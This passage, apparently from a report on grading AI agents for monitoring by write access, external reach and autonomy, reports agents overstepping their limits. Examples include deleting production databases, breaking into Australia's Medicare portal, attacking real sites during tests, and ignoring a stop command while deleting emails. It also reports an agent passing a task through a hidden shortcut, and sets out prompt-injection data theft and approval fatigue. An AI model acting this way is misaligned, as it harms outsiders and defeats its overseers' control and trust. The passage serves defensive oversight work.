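A similar case two months earlier shows that an agent can reach the wrong system without finding a stray token. Fortune (2026) reports that engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a new website when the agent began destroying a live system, including a database with years of course data. A setup mistake on a new laptop had caused the automation to misidentify which parts were real and which were safe to delete.

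Grigorev published his own timeline as alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He had added the new website to an existing setup in Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure from written instructions. The same setup already managed his course platform, so an agent working on the website could also destroy the platform. One of the database's tables had 1,943,200 rows. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, found a surviving copy of the database and restored it about 22 hours after he paid for faster support. While he waited, he turned on deletion protection and set up more backups.

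Both businesses got their data back because their cloud provider could recover it. Neither could have safely counted on this, so an operator should test a backup that the agent can't reach before giving the agent permission to delete anything important.

### Why read-only access is not harmless

Read-only access ranks lowest because it leaves the data unchanged, but it can still lead to serious harm. Suppose a hospital gives its staff an assistant that can search every patient's records but not change them. A doctor asks it for a summary before an appointment, and the summary leaves out a penicillin allergy that appears only in an old letter. If she relies on the summary, she may prescribe the wrong drug.

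The assistant could also reveal information to the wrong person. For example, a receptionist might ask why a patient is coming in, and the assistant, whose account can open the full record, might mention a psychiatric diagnosis that the receptionist has no right to see. This disclosure leaves the database unchanged, but it is harder to reverse than most edits because restoring a backup can't make the diagnosis private again. The harm could spread much further if the assistant could also send data outside the hospital.

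Security researchers call the underlying weakness the confused deputy problem, in which a program with broad authority uses it on behalf of someone who has less. Surapani and colleagues argue that an agent needs authorisation for reads as well as writes, even though the consequences differ. At the hospital, the software has to check both that the assistant's account can open a record and that the person asking is entitled to see it.

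The practitioners in the study by Salerno and colleagues were similarly more comfortable granting limited, low-risk access, and they set firmer limits on sensitive data, destructive actions and privileged access.

Some existing controls mainly target changes. For organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, Claude Code sessions start in manual mode by default. In that mode, the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. These prompts help prevent unwanted changes and leaks, but they may do little to stop the agent from reading a file it shouldn't.

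A monitor for the hospital's assistant would therefore have to track what the assistant reads. It could compare each record the assistant opens with the user's role and appointments, and stop the assistant if it opened 3,000 records in an hour for a doctor with twenty patients that day. Surapani and colleagues list how to limit this kind of accumulation among the main unsolved problems in authorising agents.

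An operator should record both the type of access a system has and how sensitive the data is. A read-only assistant that looks up a hospital's visiting hours needs very little monitoring, but one that searches patient records may need more than an agent that can edit the canteen menu.

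## External actions: reaching systems and people outside the operator's control

An external action crosses the trust boundary, the line between the systems an operator controls or has approved and everything else. The hospital's assistant would be taking an external action if it sent a patient's record to someone outside the hospital. The business owner's trust boundary includes her customer database and the cloud service she pays to host it, but not her customers' inboxes, her suppliers' ordering systems or other people's websites.

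### Why external reach is a separate criterion

An agent can have either write access or external reach without having the other. An agent that can only update stock counts in the owner's database can do lasting damage, but mostly to her. One that can only look up competitors' prices on the web can't change her files, but every lookup sends a request to someone else's server. An operator who ranked these two agents by write access alone would barely monitor the one that browses.

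The owner chose to use an agent and can accept the risk to her own records, but outsiders did not make that choice and may not know that an agent is involved. In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had appropriated wiki sites, including a German one, as improvised message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it, so the people who ran the German site could not count on OpenAI to warn them.

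The owner also can't undo most external actions herself. If her agent orders 5,000 mugs instead of 50, the supplier decides whether to cancel the order. If the agent leaks her customer list, she can ask the recipient to delete it, but she can't check that they did, or that they hadn't already passed it on. She may also have to notify her customers and a regulator, and some customers may claim compensation.

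### Why browsing is more than reading

A web address can carry text as well as the name of a site. When someone searches for "blue running shoes", the browser usually puts those words in the address it requests, and the search company's server can record them. If an agent with permission to browse can open any address it composes, it can send out anything it has read by including it in the address. Whoever runs the receiving server gets the text even if no page loads.

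Images and links in a chatbot's replies can leak data for the same reason. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that even a link the user has to click can leak data.

Even an email to the agent's own user can reach systems outside the operator's control. Willison reports that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork let agents send such emails without approval, and that opening one could trigger requests to outside websites because the message could contain external images. Classifying an agent's tools therefore has to take into account what happens after they run.

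Developers have responded by limiting which web addresses an agent can request. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT restricts outgoing requests that could transfer sensitive data. The page-fetching tool in Anthropic's Claude chatbot can open only addresses that the user typed or that Claude's search tool returned. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, reports in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that some developers stop agents from automatically fetching any address that isn't already publicly indexed.

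These limits still apply when hidden instructions have fooled the model, which is their advantage over asking the model to be careful. But they can have gaps, such as one that a security researcher found in Anthropic's rule and Anthropic has since closed. Willison takes the existence of Lockdown Mode as a sign that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined data thief.

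### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a set of three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The owner's agent has all three if it can read her customer list, reads whatever strangers type into her sign-up form, and can send email. The spammer's instruction in the form could then make the agent email him the whole list.

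The attack works because a language model receives the owner's request and the spammer's text as one stream and can't reliably tell which has authority. Willison distrusts products that claim to filter out such attacks, because even if a filter catches 95% of them, an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. He advises removing one of the three capabilities, and he thinks external communication is usually the easiest to restrict without making the system much less useful.

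He also warns that users can assemble the combination by accident. A person might connect one tool that reads her files, another that reads public web pages and a third that posts messages. Each developer may have secured its own tool, but none of them chose the combination.

The trifecta covers only data theft. An agent with no external communication could still carry out a hidden instruction from the spammer to delete the customer list, because deleting it doesn't require sending data anywhere.

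### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the trifecta to cover this kind of damage. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

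"Change state" means using write access. The three properties allow eight combinations. The last four examples in this table come from Meta, and the first four are illustrations.

| Untrusted input | Sensitive access | Can change state or communicate externally | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | An agent that answers staff questions from the shop's own list of opening hours |
| Yes | No | No | An agent that summarises a downloaded file of strangers' product reviews |
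| No | Yes | No | An agent that answers the owner's questions about sales figures she typed in herself |
| No | No | Yes | An agent that writes and runs practice programs in an empty test environment, on the owner's instructions alone |
| Yes | Yes | No | A travel assistant that searches the web and holds a traveller's private details, but can't book or pay until a person confirms |
| Yes | No | Yes | A research assistant that visits any website and fills in forms, using a browser with no logged-in accounts and little private data |
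| No | Yes | Yes | A coding agent that changes a company's live systems, but reads only material from trusted authors |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | An email agent that reads messages from strangers, searches the whole inbox and sends replies |

A hidden instruction in the product reviews could still distort the summary, but that agent has nothing private to leak and cannot act. The email agent is the only one in the table that breaks the rule. Meta says such an agent should not operate autonomously and needs, at a minimum, supervision, either by a person who approves its actions or through "another reliable means of validation".

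The operator can instead redesign the email agent to remove one property. The agent could read only messages from trusted senders, so a spammer's instruction would never reach the model. It could run in a test environment with no real inbox. Or it could email trusted recipients on its own, with a person checking any other message before it goes out.

An agent can also change properties partway through a session, if the operator manages the change carefully. In Meta's example, an agent first uses the open internet without access to anything sensitive. It gains access to internal systems only after its ability to communicate has been permanently disabled.

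Some agents that comply with the rule still rely on human approval. The travel assistant, for example, stays within the limit because a person confirms each booking. If she confirms everything without looking, the assistant can in effect book and pay by itself, so it has all three properties. Meta acknowledges that a design can fail this way, and the Frontier Model Forum similarly asks whether prompts that users click through create an illusion of oversight.

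### Objections to the rule

Meta's original diagram labelled every combination of two properties "safe". Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, praised the rule but disagreed with that label for one pair. He argued that an agent that reads untrusted input and can change state may do harm even without access to private data or sensitive systems. For instance, the research assistant in the table might read a web page with a hidden instruction to post a fraudulent link on a public forum. Willison saw no neat remedy, because an exception for this pair would complicate a simple rule.

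Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive access" includes access to any sensitive system, whether or not it is private. An agent without such access can write and communicate freely, but only with systems that don't matter to its user's security. He gave the example of an agent in a tightly closed-off environment. Meta also changed the diagram's label from "safe" to "lower risk".

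Ayzenberg's reply works for a closed-off agent but is less convincing for Meta's own research assistant, which can submit forms to any site on the web. Harm to a stranger's forum matters to the people who use it, even if it doesn't affect the user's security. If Meta counted every outside system that an agent could harm as sensitive, any agent with open web access would have all three properties, and the rule would require someone to supervise it. An operator deciding what to monitor should probably use that stricter reading, because the people outside the trust boundary had no say in the design.

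The rule also counts properties separately for each session, which is a problem when an agent has lasting memory. The security blog post *Agents Rule of Two* (mbgsec, 2025) asks whether "change state" includes the agent's own internal state, and argues that including it would be crucial for agents that keep notes between sessions. The Frontier Model Forum warns that malicious instructions can stay in an agent's memory and resurface in later decisions. If the owner's agent saves a spammer's instruction today and reads its notes in a new session tomorrow, the instruction will still be there.

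Meta says the rule doesn't cover agents' own mistakes or excessive permissions. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database could access and change a sensitive system, and published accounts don't attribute the deletion to hidden instructions. If everything the agent read was trustworthy, the rule would have allowed it to run unsupervised.

Prompt injection still appears to be unsolved. In 2025, researchers including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested 12 published defences against attackers who could keep adapting. Attack success rates for most of the defences were originally reported as near zero, but according to Willison, the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

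Newer results look much better. In a test of Claude Code that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Anthropic models in the agent's auto mode. Willison wants more independent confirmation and doubts that auto mode could stop one kind of attack he describes. The attempts covered only 72 scenarios, and the earlier study showed that a near-zero success rate may mean little once attackers adapt. The test is good evidence that fewer attacks on that product will succeed, but it only weakly supports giving every agent all three properties.

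Agents that fully resisted prompt injection would still pose much of the external risk. In several incidents in 2026, agents reached outsiders' systems while pursuing tasks their operators had given them.

### The Medicare portal

In the early hours of June 19, 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released to parliament. The internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, had been assigned to research medical spending.

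OpenAI later told the Australian government that the agent had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The portal held aggregate statistics, separate from the systems that process individual claims. The breach did little direct damage, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later described it as minor.

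It still clearly shows why external reach needs its own assessment. Looking up public spending figures sounds like a read-only task, and the agent needed no write access to anything of OpenAI's. An operator using the Rule of Two might also have counted only two properties, because the agent processed web material and could send requests but did not start with access to Medicare's private files. The agent gained that access by going outside its task, and the assessment would have been wrong from then on.

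Nobody on either side stopped the agent at the time. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by August 12, after a retrospective review of billions of evaluation and training runs. On September 10, almost twelve weeks after the breach, it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff found the message the next day. Albanese complained about the delay and said investigators would also examine why the government's systems had not detected the breach.

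The agency then had to confirm the weakness and secure its systems. It has since switched off the portal and is moving the public data elsewhere, according to Diario TI's *Un agente de OpenAI accedió sin autorización a un portal de Medicare* (2026). Diario TI also reports that the research group Transluce found three more cases of agents probing websites for weaknesses after failing to get information in normal ways. Transluce saw no evidence that any of those attempts succeeded and linked only two of them directly to OpenAI's agents.

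OpenAI may face no legal consequences. The agent's access broke no current Australian law, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, and the federal police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government is considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to prevent such behaviour. Until lawmakers decide, outsiders may have to cover the cost of an intrusion themselves, and an operator can't predict what it will owe them.

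### Tests that reached the real internet

The UK's AISI had a similar problem in July 2026, in a test that deliberately gave agents internet access. The agents had to break into simulated networks and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI let them use the live internet so that they could download tools, as a real attacker would, and switched off the models' cyber classifiers to measure what the models could do. AISI told the agents which simulated networks they could attack, but not what they were allowed to do on the open internet, according to OpenAI (2026).

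AISI (2026) counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* attributes two of the actions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the behaviour to Anthropic's Mythos 5. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no resulting harm, according to its technical paper, quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026).

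The 8% figure doesn't estimate how often a deployed assistant would do something similar, because AISI had asked the agents to attack computers and had removed some of their safeguards. The test does show that agents can have access beyond what their operator intends. AISI meant the agents to attack only the simulated networks, but their internet connection let them reach much further.

AISI discovered the problem on July 28, three days after the evaluation started, when its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. AISI contained the activity within about an hour. Staff therefore caught the problem by monitoring the network connection, where they could see data leaving regardless of how the agents described their actions.

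In other tests, the operators thought there was no internet connection to monitor. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, meant to isolate OpenAI's models and told them they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake left them online. A fictional target also had the same name as a real website, and a model attacked that site as if it were part of the exercise. OpenAI says Irregular has found no impact beyond the site's own data, although the audit was still going on when OpenAI published its account in August.

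Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) reports that models in a separate OpenAI test escaped a contained environment and reached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI later found the incident had affected more outside organisations than it first reported. The Insider's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare* reports that Google has acknowledged that a Gemini model entered three companies' systems during tests in May, and that Google is at least the fourth major developer to report such an intrusion this year.

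All of these incidents happened in developers' internal work or in tests, several with reduced safeguards, so they provide little evidence of how often ordinary products cross the trust boundary. However, a business can misconfigure a supposedly isolated agent and leave it online just as easily as a testing company can, and it may have fewer people who would notice.

### Measuring what a system can reach

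If asked beforehand, Irregular's staff would have said the models could not reach the internet, and a risk assessment based on that answer would have put the system in the wrong category. As with effective permissions, the operator has to establish what the system can actually do.

An operator can test whether an agent's environment is isolated by running a harmless program inside it that tries to contact a server the operator controls. If the request arrives, the environment is not isolated. The operator should try every route the agent might use, including web requests, email and software downloads, and repeat the test whenever someone changes the configuration. A failed request proves only that one route was closed at that moment, so the operator should also record all traffic leaving the environment, using a system the agent can't alter.

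Approved services also need checking. An email provider may be inside the owner's trust boundary, but it delivers messages to anyone with an address. A shared folder may be on a trusted company's servers and still be open to the public. For each service, the operator should find out who can receive what the agent sends or stores through it.

Testers can give fictional targets domain names reserved for testing, such as those ending in ".test", which can never belong to a public website. That would have prevented the coincidence in Irregular's test, although the models would still have been online.

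Once an operator knows which outside systems and people an agent can reach, it can often restrict that access. An agent that orders stock might need to contact only three suppliers, so the operator can block every other destination at the network level. Someone still has to monitor what the agent orders from those three. If the operator can't determine where an agent can send things, it should assume that the agent can reach outsiders and monitor it accordingly.

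## Autonomy: how long a system acts between human checks

Autonomy is how much a system does between human checks. A more autonomous system can take more actions before anyone has a chance to notice a problem. Write access and external reach determine how much harm each of those actions could do.

### Why autonomy depends on the deployment

The business owner's agent could wait for her approval before each merge or work through the whole database while she sleeps, using the same model, tools and credentials in either case.

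*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, and distinguishes autonomy from the range of things an agent can do. An agent whose only tool is a calculator is highly autonomous if it runs unsupervised in the background all day, while an agent with many tools has low autonomy if it keeps stopping for feedback.

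Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes autonomy as the joint result of how the model behaves, how the user supervises it and how the product is designed. For example, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which gave users extra chances to check its work. A user can remove such chances by turning off approval prompts, and a developer can remove them for thousands of users by changing a default setting.

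Telling a model to check with its user is an unreliable way to limit its autonomy. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. An operator should count a pause as a check only if software outside the model enforces it.

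### Five levels of autonomy

Feng and colleagues define five levels by the role that remains for the user. This table applies them to the owner's customer list.

| Level | User's role | Who does what | The customer list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request | The owner goes through the records and asks the agent whether two entries look alike |
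| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over at any time | The owner checks names while the agent standardises phone numbers |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads the work and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences | The agent asks how to treat relatives at one address, then does the merging |
| 4 | Approver | The agent involves the user only when it is stuck, needs credentials or needs a consequential action signed off | The agent merges records by itself but asks before deleting any |
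| 5 | Observer | The agent makes every decision, and the user can only read its logs or use an emergency off-switch | The agent tidies the list every night without asking anything |

Some of these names have the opposite meaning elsewhere. In an older scale by Morris and colleagues, summarised in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the AI is the consultant when it acts only at a person's request, whereas in the scheme by Feng and colleagues, the user is the consultant and the agent leads. Two vendors could both describe their products as "consultant" level and mean very different amounts of autonomy.

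The levels show who makes the decisions, but they don't measure how long the agent goes without a check. A level 4 agent that must ask before deleting records might stop every two minutes on one job and run for nine hours on another that involves no deletions. Required approvals also don't always reduce the risk by much. Feng and colleagues conclude that a level 5 agent that can earn money on its own poses similar risks to a level 4 agent that needs only a simple approval to do the same. They list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems of level 4.

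They think the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They suggest exceptions for closed environments, where mistakes can't affect the outside world, and for work so complex that a user would introduce more errors than she caught.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates, in which an outside body would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. Adding a tool that can change a database might invalidate the certificate. Even without a certificate, an operator can reassess an agent's autonomy when its tools change. If the owner let her agent run overnight when it could only list duplicates, she should reconsider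 the overnight runs before giving it permission to delete those duplicates.

### How risk grows with the number of steps

Suppose an agent has the same chance, p, of taking a harmful action at every step, regardless of what happened at earlier steps. Its chance of getting through one step safely is 1 − p, and its chance of getting through n steps safely is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one harmful action in n steps is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

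| Number of steps | If p is 1 in 10,000 | If p is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |

An agent that seems very safe at each step can therefore be quite likely to do harm eventually. If the owner's agent takes 50 steps a night and p is 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one harmful action is 0.5% on any one night but 63% over 200 nights.

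The formula gives the same probability of a harmful action for one run of 1,000 steps as for twenty runs of 50, but shorter runs let a person find the problem sooner. If the harmful action is equally likely at any point, an average of about 25 more steps follow it before a check at the end of a 50-step run, compared with about 500 in a 1,000-step run. Autonomy therefore multiplies the other risks, because an agent with write access can change more records in those extra steps, and one with external reach can email more customers.

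These values of p are only illustrations, and an operator will rarely know the real value. Even if an agent takes 10,000 steps in testing without doing any harm, the true rate of harmful actions could plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000 steps, the upper end of a 95% confidence range. At that rate, the agent would have a 26% chance of taking at least one harmful action over 1,000 steps.

### When one mistake leads to another

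In real tasks, an agent's steps often affect each other. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, calls independent errors a useful starting assumption that experiments have not confirmed. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies a similar assumption to whether agents finish their tasks. Under that assumption, an agent with a 50% chance of completing each day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The paper describes its evidence for this pattern as only suggestive.

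*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim et al., 2026) analyzes 2,518 agent runs on standard tests of software engineering, computer use and biological data analysis. Human annotators marked the first wrong step in each run. In the software and computer-use runs, where every step was labeled, a wrong step made the next one roughly 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong. After a first mistake, agents solved the task only 30.5% of the time, and 38.5% of the time they never detected the mistake.

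A "wrong step" here is a decision that leads away from solving the task. It doesn't necessarily harm anyone, so these results can't give us a value for p, but they show how one error can lead to several. For example, if the owner's agent misreads a record, it may merge two customers, delete the leftover record and then email the wrong person.

A model's earlier mistakes can lead it to make more, which *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls self-conditioning. A manual review of failed runs on three agent benchmarks found a similar pattern in an estimated 20%, 33% and 48% of them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit.

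When errors cluster like this, the simple formula can overstate how many runs go wrong and understate how badly they go wrong. Suppose that one task in a hundred contains a misleading instruction, which gives the agent a 1% chance of a harmful action at each step, and that the other ninety-nine tasks carry no risk. The average is still 1 in 10,000 per step. But only about 1% of 1,000-step runs include a harmful action, compared with 9.5% under the original assumptions, and those runs include about ten each. *The Horizon Gap* similarly concludes that long runs tend to either go well or go badly off course, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict which.

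The formula also understates the risk if an operator estimates p from short tests and the agent becomes less reliable later in a long run. It is more useful for comparing two ways of deploying the same agent than for forecasting how often either will cause harm.

How long an agent can safely run between checks also depends on whether its environment exposes its mistakes. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents often recovered from errors they had not noticed, because feedback from the environment exposed them. Computer-use agents were more likely to notice an error but fail to recover from it. The owner's database gives little such feedback, since it will merge the records of a father and son without returning an error.

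A successful result doesn't show that the run was harmless, either. In one case from the study, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest folder it could find. The benchmark scored the run as solved, even though the folder held the only copy of a long-running experiment and clearing it destroyed weeks of computation.

### How long people let agents run

For a study of autonomy published in February 2026, Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its API. Claude scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and Anthropic averaged the scores for groups of similar calls. Automated system health checks scored 8.0 for autonomy but 1.1 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records at users' request scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Few groups scored high on both, which supports assessing autonomy separately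 from what an agent can damage.

About 80% of the calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. At that average rate, an agent would still take about eight irreversible actions in a 1,000-call run, although some kinds of agent probably take far more than others.

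The figures on human involvement are probably too high. Anthropic treats them as upper bounds because, when it checked the labels by hand, it found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. However, some customers may review their agents' work later, where Anthropic can't see it. Some of the riskiest calls seem to have come from security tests. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and the sample gives extra weight to agents that make many calls.

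The most serious limit on measuring autonomy is that Anthropic couldn't link calls to its API into complete runs. It could estimate whether a human was involved in a call, but not how many calls an agent made between human checks.

Anthropic can follow complete sessions in its own product, Claude Code, and measured how long turns last there. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday to more routine work.

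Minutes are an imperfect measure of autonomy, because a faster model can take more actions in the same time and several agents can work in parallel. The data are also fairly old for such a fast-changing product, since they predate Anthropic's switch in August to auto mode, its automated replacement for most approval prompts. The robotics company Nuro already uses auto mode to run research agents overnight.

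Anthropic also found that people supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users watch the agent and step in when necessary. That is plausible, but interruptions are weak evidence of safety monitoring. Users most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input.

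In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of software practitioners said they interrupt or redirect agents when needed, and 40.2% said they let an agent run with little active monitoring. Some respondents evidently do both, depending on the task.

Human involvement also seems to fall as tasks become more complex. In the API sample, 87% of calls for the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% for the most complex. Complex tasks usually take more steps, so people may be checking least in the runs where mistakes can accumulate most.

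### Whether approving each action counts as oversight

Requiring an agent to ask permission before every action limits its autonomy only if the person reviewing the requests would refuse a dangerous one.

To test whether people refuse dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did no harm if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Auto mode's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

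The check stopped 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped 6 that the check had allowed. About 110 commands got past both. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they weren't risking their own code, and developers might be more careful with real projects. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual, but they didn't know what the study was measuring. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% is a difference between different people. Those who had got through more than 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start. Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate for the comparison, and a check can catch more dangerous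 commands just by blocking more commands overall.

These weaknesses could change the exact numbers, but they probably can't explain the whole gap between 13.6% and 89%. The study is good evidence that people can miss obvious dangers when they approve a long series of coding commands, but weaker evidence about other settings.

Yan's independent study, by contrast, found no clear advantage for automated review. Yan asked 113 people without professional software backgrounds to supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. People who approved each action separately let through about 40% of the overreaching ones, while an automated reviewer, not the one Anthropic used, let through about 46%. People also did much better than in Anthropic's test, perhaps because they saw far fewer prompts and the prompts concerned more familiar matters, such as spending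 money or sending messages. The study is a single-author preprint, and its participants had nothing real at stake either.

A third group in Yan's study set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but let through more of the overreaching actions, about 60%. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they approved most of the overreach themselves when the agent asked. Reducing the number of prompts doesn't guarantee better decisions.

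Fatigue still seems to contribute to the problem. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as limited and describes a reviewer who reads five requests carefully but would approve a malicious one after three hundred routine ones. The paper relies on modelling rather than a study of people, but practitioners report similar habits. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them, and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers expect attackers to cause approval fatigue deliberately.

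Even an alert person may lack the information she needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the user had approved a prompt that didn't make the consequences clear. For example, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the program will do.

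A combination of actions may also be dangerous. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that a single request may not contain the information needed to judge it. The owner might approve copying her customer list to a shared folder, and an hour later approve making the folder public so a designer can fetch a logo. Each request looks reasonable, but approving both makes the customer list public.

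People may judge an agent's plan more carefully than its individual actions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of single permission requests. A plan shows what the agent is trying to achieve, and users see it before repeated approvals can dull their attention. The comparison is limited because most single requests are harmless, and users may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach. The agent may also fail to follow a good plan.

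### What a person needs to oversee an agent

Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 publication from the research institute Data & Society, argue that putting a human in the loop is not enough. They set four conditions for effective oversight:

- The person knows what the system can do and how it tends to fail.
- She can see enough of what it is doing.
- She has real control over how it works.
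- She can intervene in time.

A pause button does very little to meet this requirement if the person overseeing the system can't tell when to press it. Passi and Singh warn that such a person can become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for failures she had little power to prevent. They also argue that more reliable agents can be harder to oversee, because people become complacent when things usually go well.

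Their fieldwork took place in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. In one test, an agent had to calculate the average speed of a group of fruit flies. It used a single fly to represent the group, and because that fly happened to move at close to the average speed, the answer fell within the accepted range. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

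Evidence from one laboratory doesn't establish how often this happens, and its staff reviewed finished runs rather than supervising agents live. But the example shows why a person who sees only the final result may not have usefully checked the agent. Reading the full record can also be impractical. Passi and Singh cite a system in which five agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

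Anthropic's conclusion overlaps with this critique. It opposes rules that require a person to approve every action, and argues that oversight should depend on whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene when it matters. Anthropic sells agents, so it benefits from fewer mandatory approvals, but its position is consistent with much of the evidence on how people respond to prompts. Passi and Singh put more responsibility on the organisations that build and deploy agents. They want deployers to decide who can stop an agent or revoke its credentials, and to give those people the time, training and authority to do it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that the person who approves an agent's work should not benefit from approving it.

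### Measuring the time between real checks

An operator can measure autonomy from an agent's records by counting the actions and minutes between human checks. The longest gaps deserve the most attention. In Claude Code, the median turn stayed short while the longest turns nearly doubled in length, so an operator who tracked only the median would have missed the change.

The operator also has to decide what counts as a check. If the owner reads a plan, understands it and could reject it, she has checked the plan but not the actions that follow. If she approves forty commands in a minute, she has probably checked none of them.

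An operator can test whether reviewers check requests before approving them by occasionally showing them a dangerous request that can't run, as Anthropic did. If most reviewers approve it, the operator should treat the agent as if it were running without those approvals, so an agent that stops for permission every thirty seconds may count as running unchecked for eight hours.

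## Combining the criteria into a decision

An operator has to turn three facts about a system into a decision about monitoring: what it can change, whom it can reach and how long it runs between real checks. The simplest rules have a single trigger. Others sort systems into tiers, place them in a matrix or calculate a score, and each approach misjudges some systems.

### A single trigger

An operator could monitor every system that has at least one tool. She would only have to check each system's list of tools, so she would need little expertise and would find it hard to talk herself into an exception.

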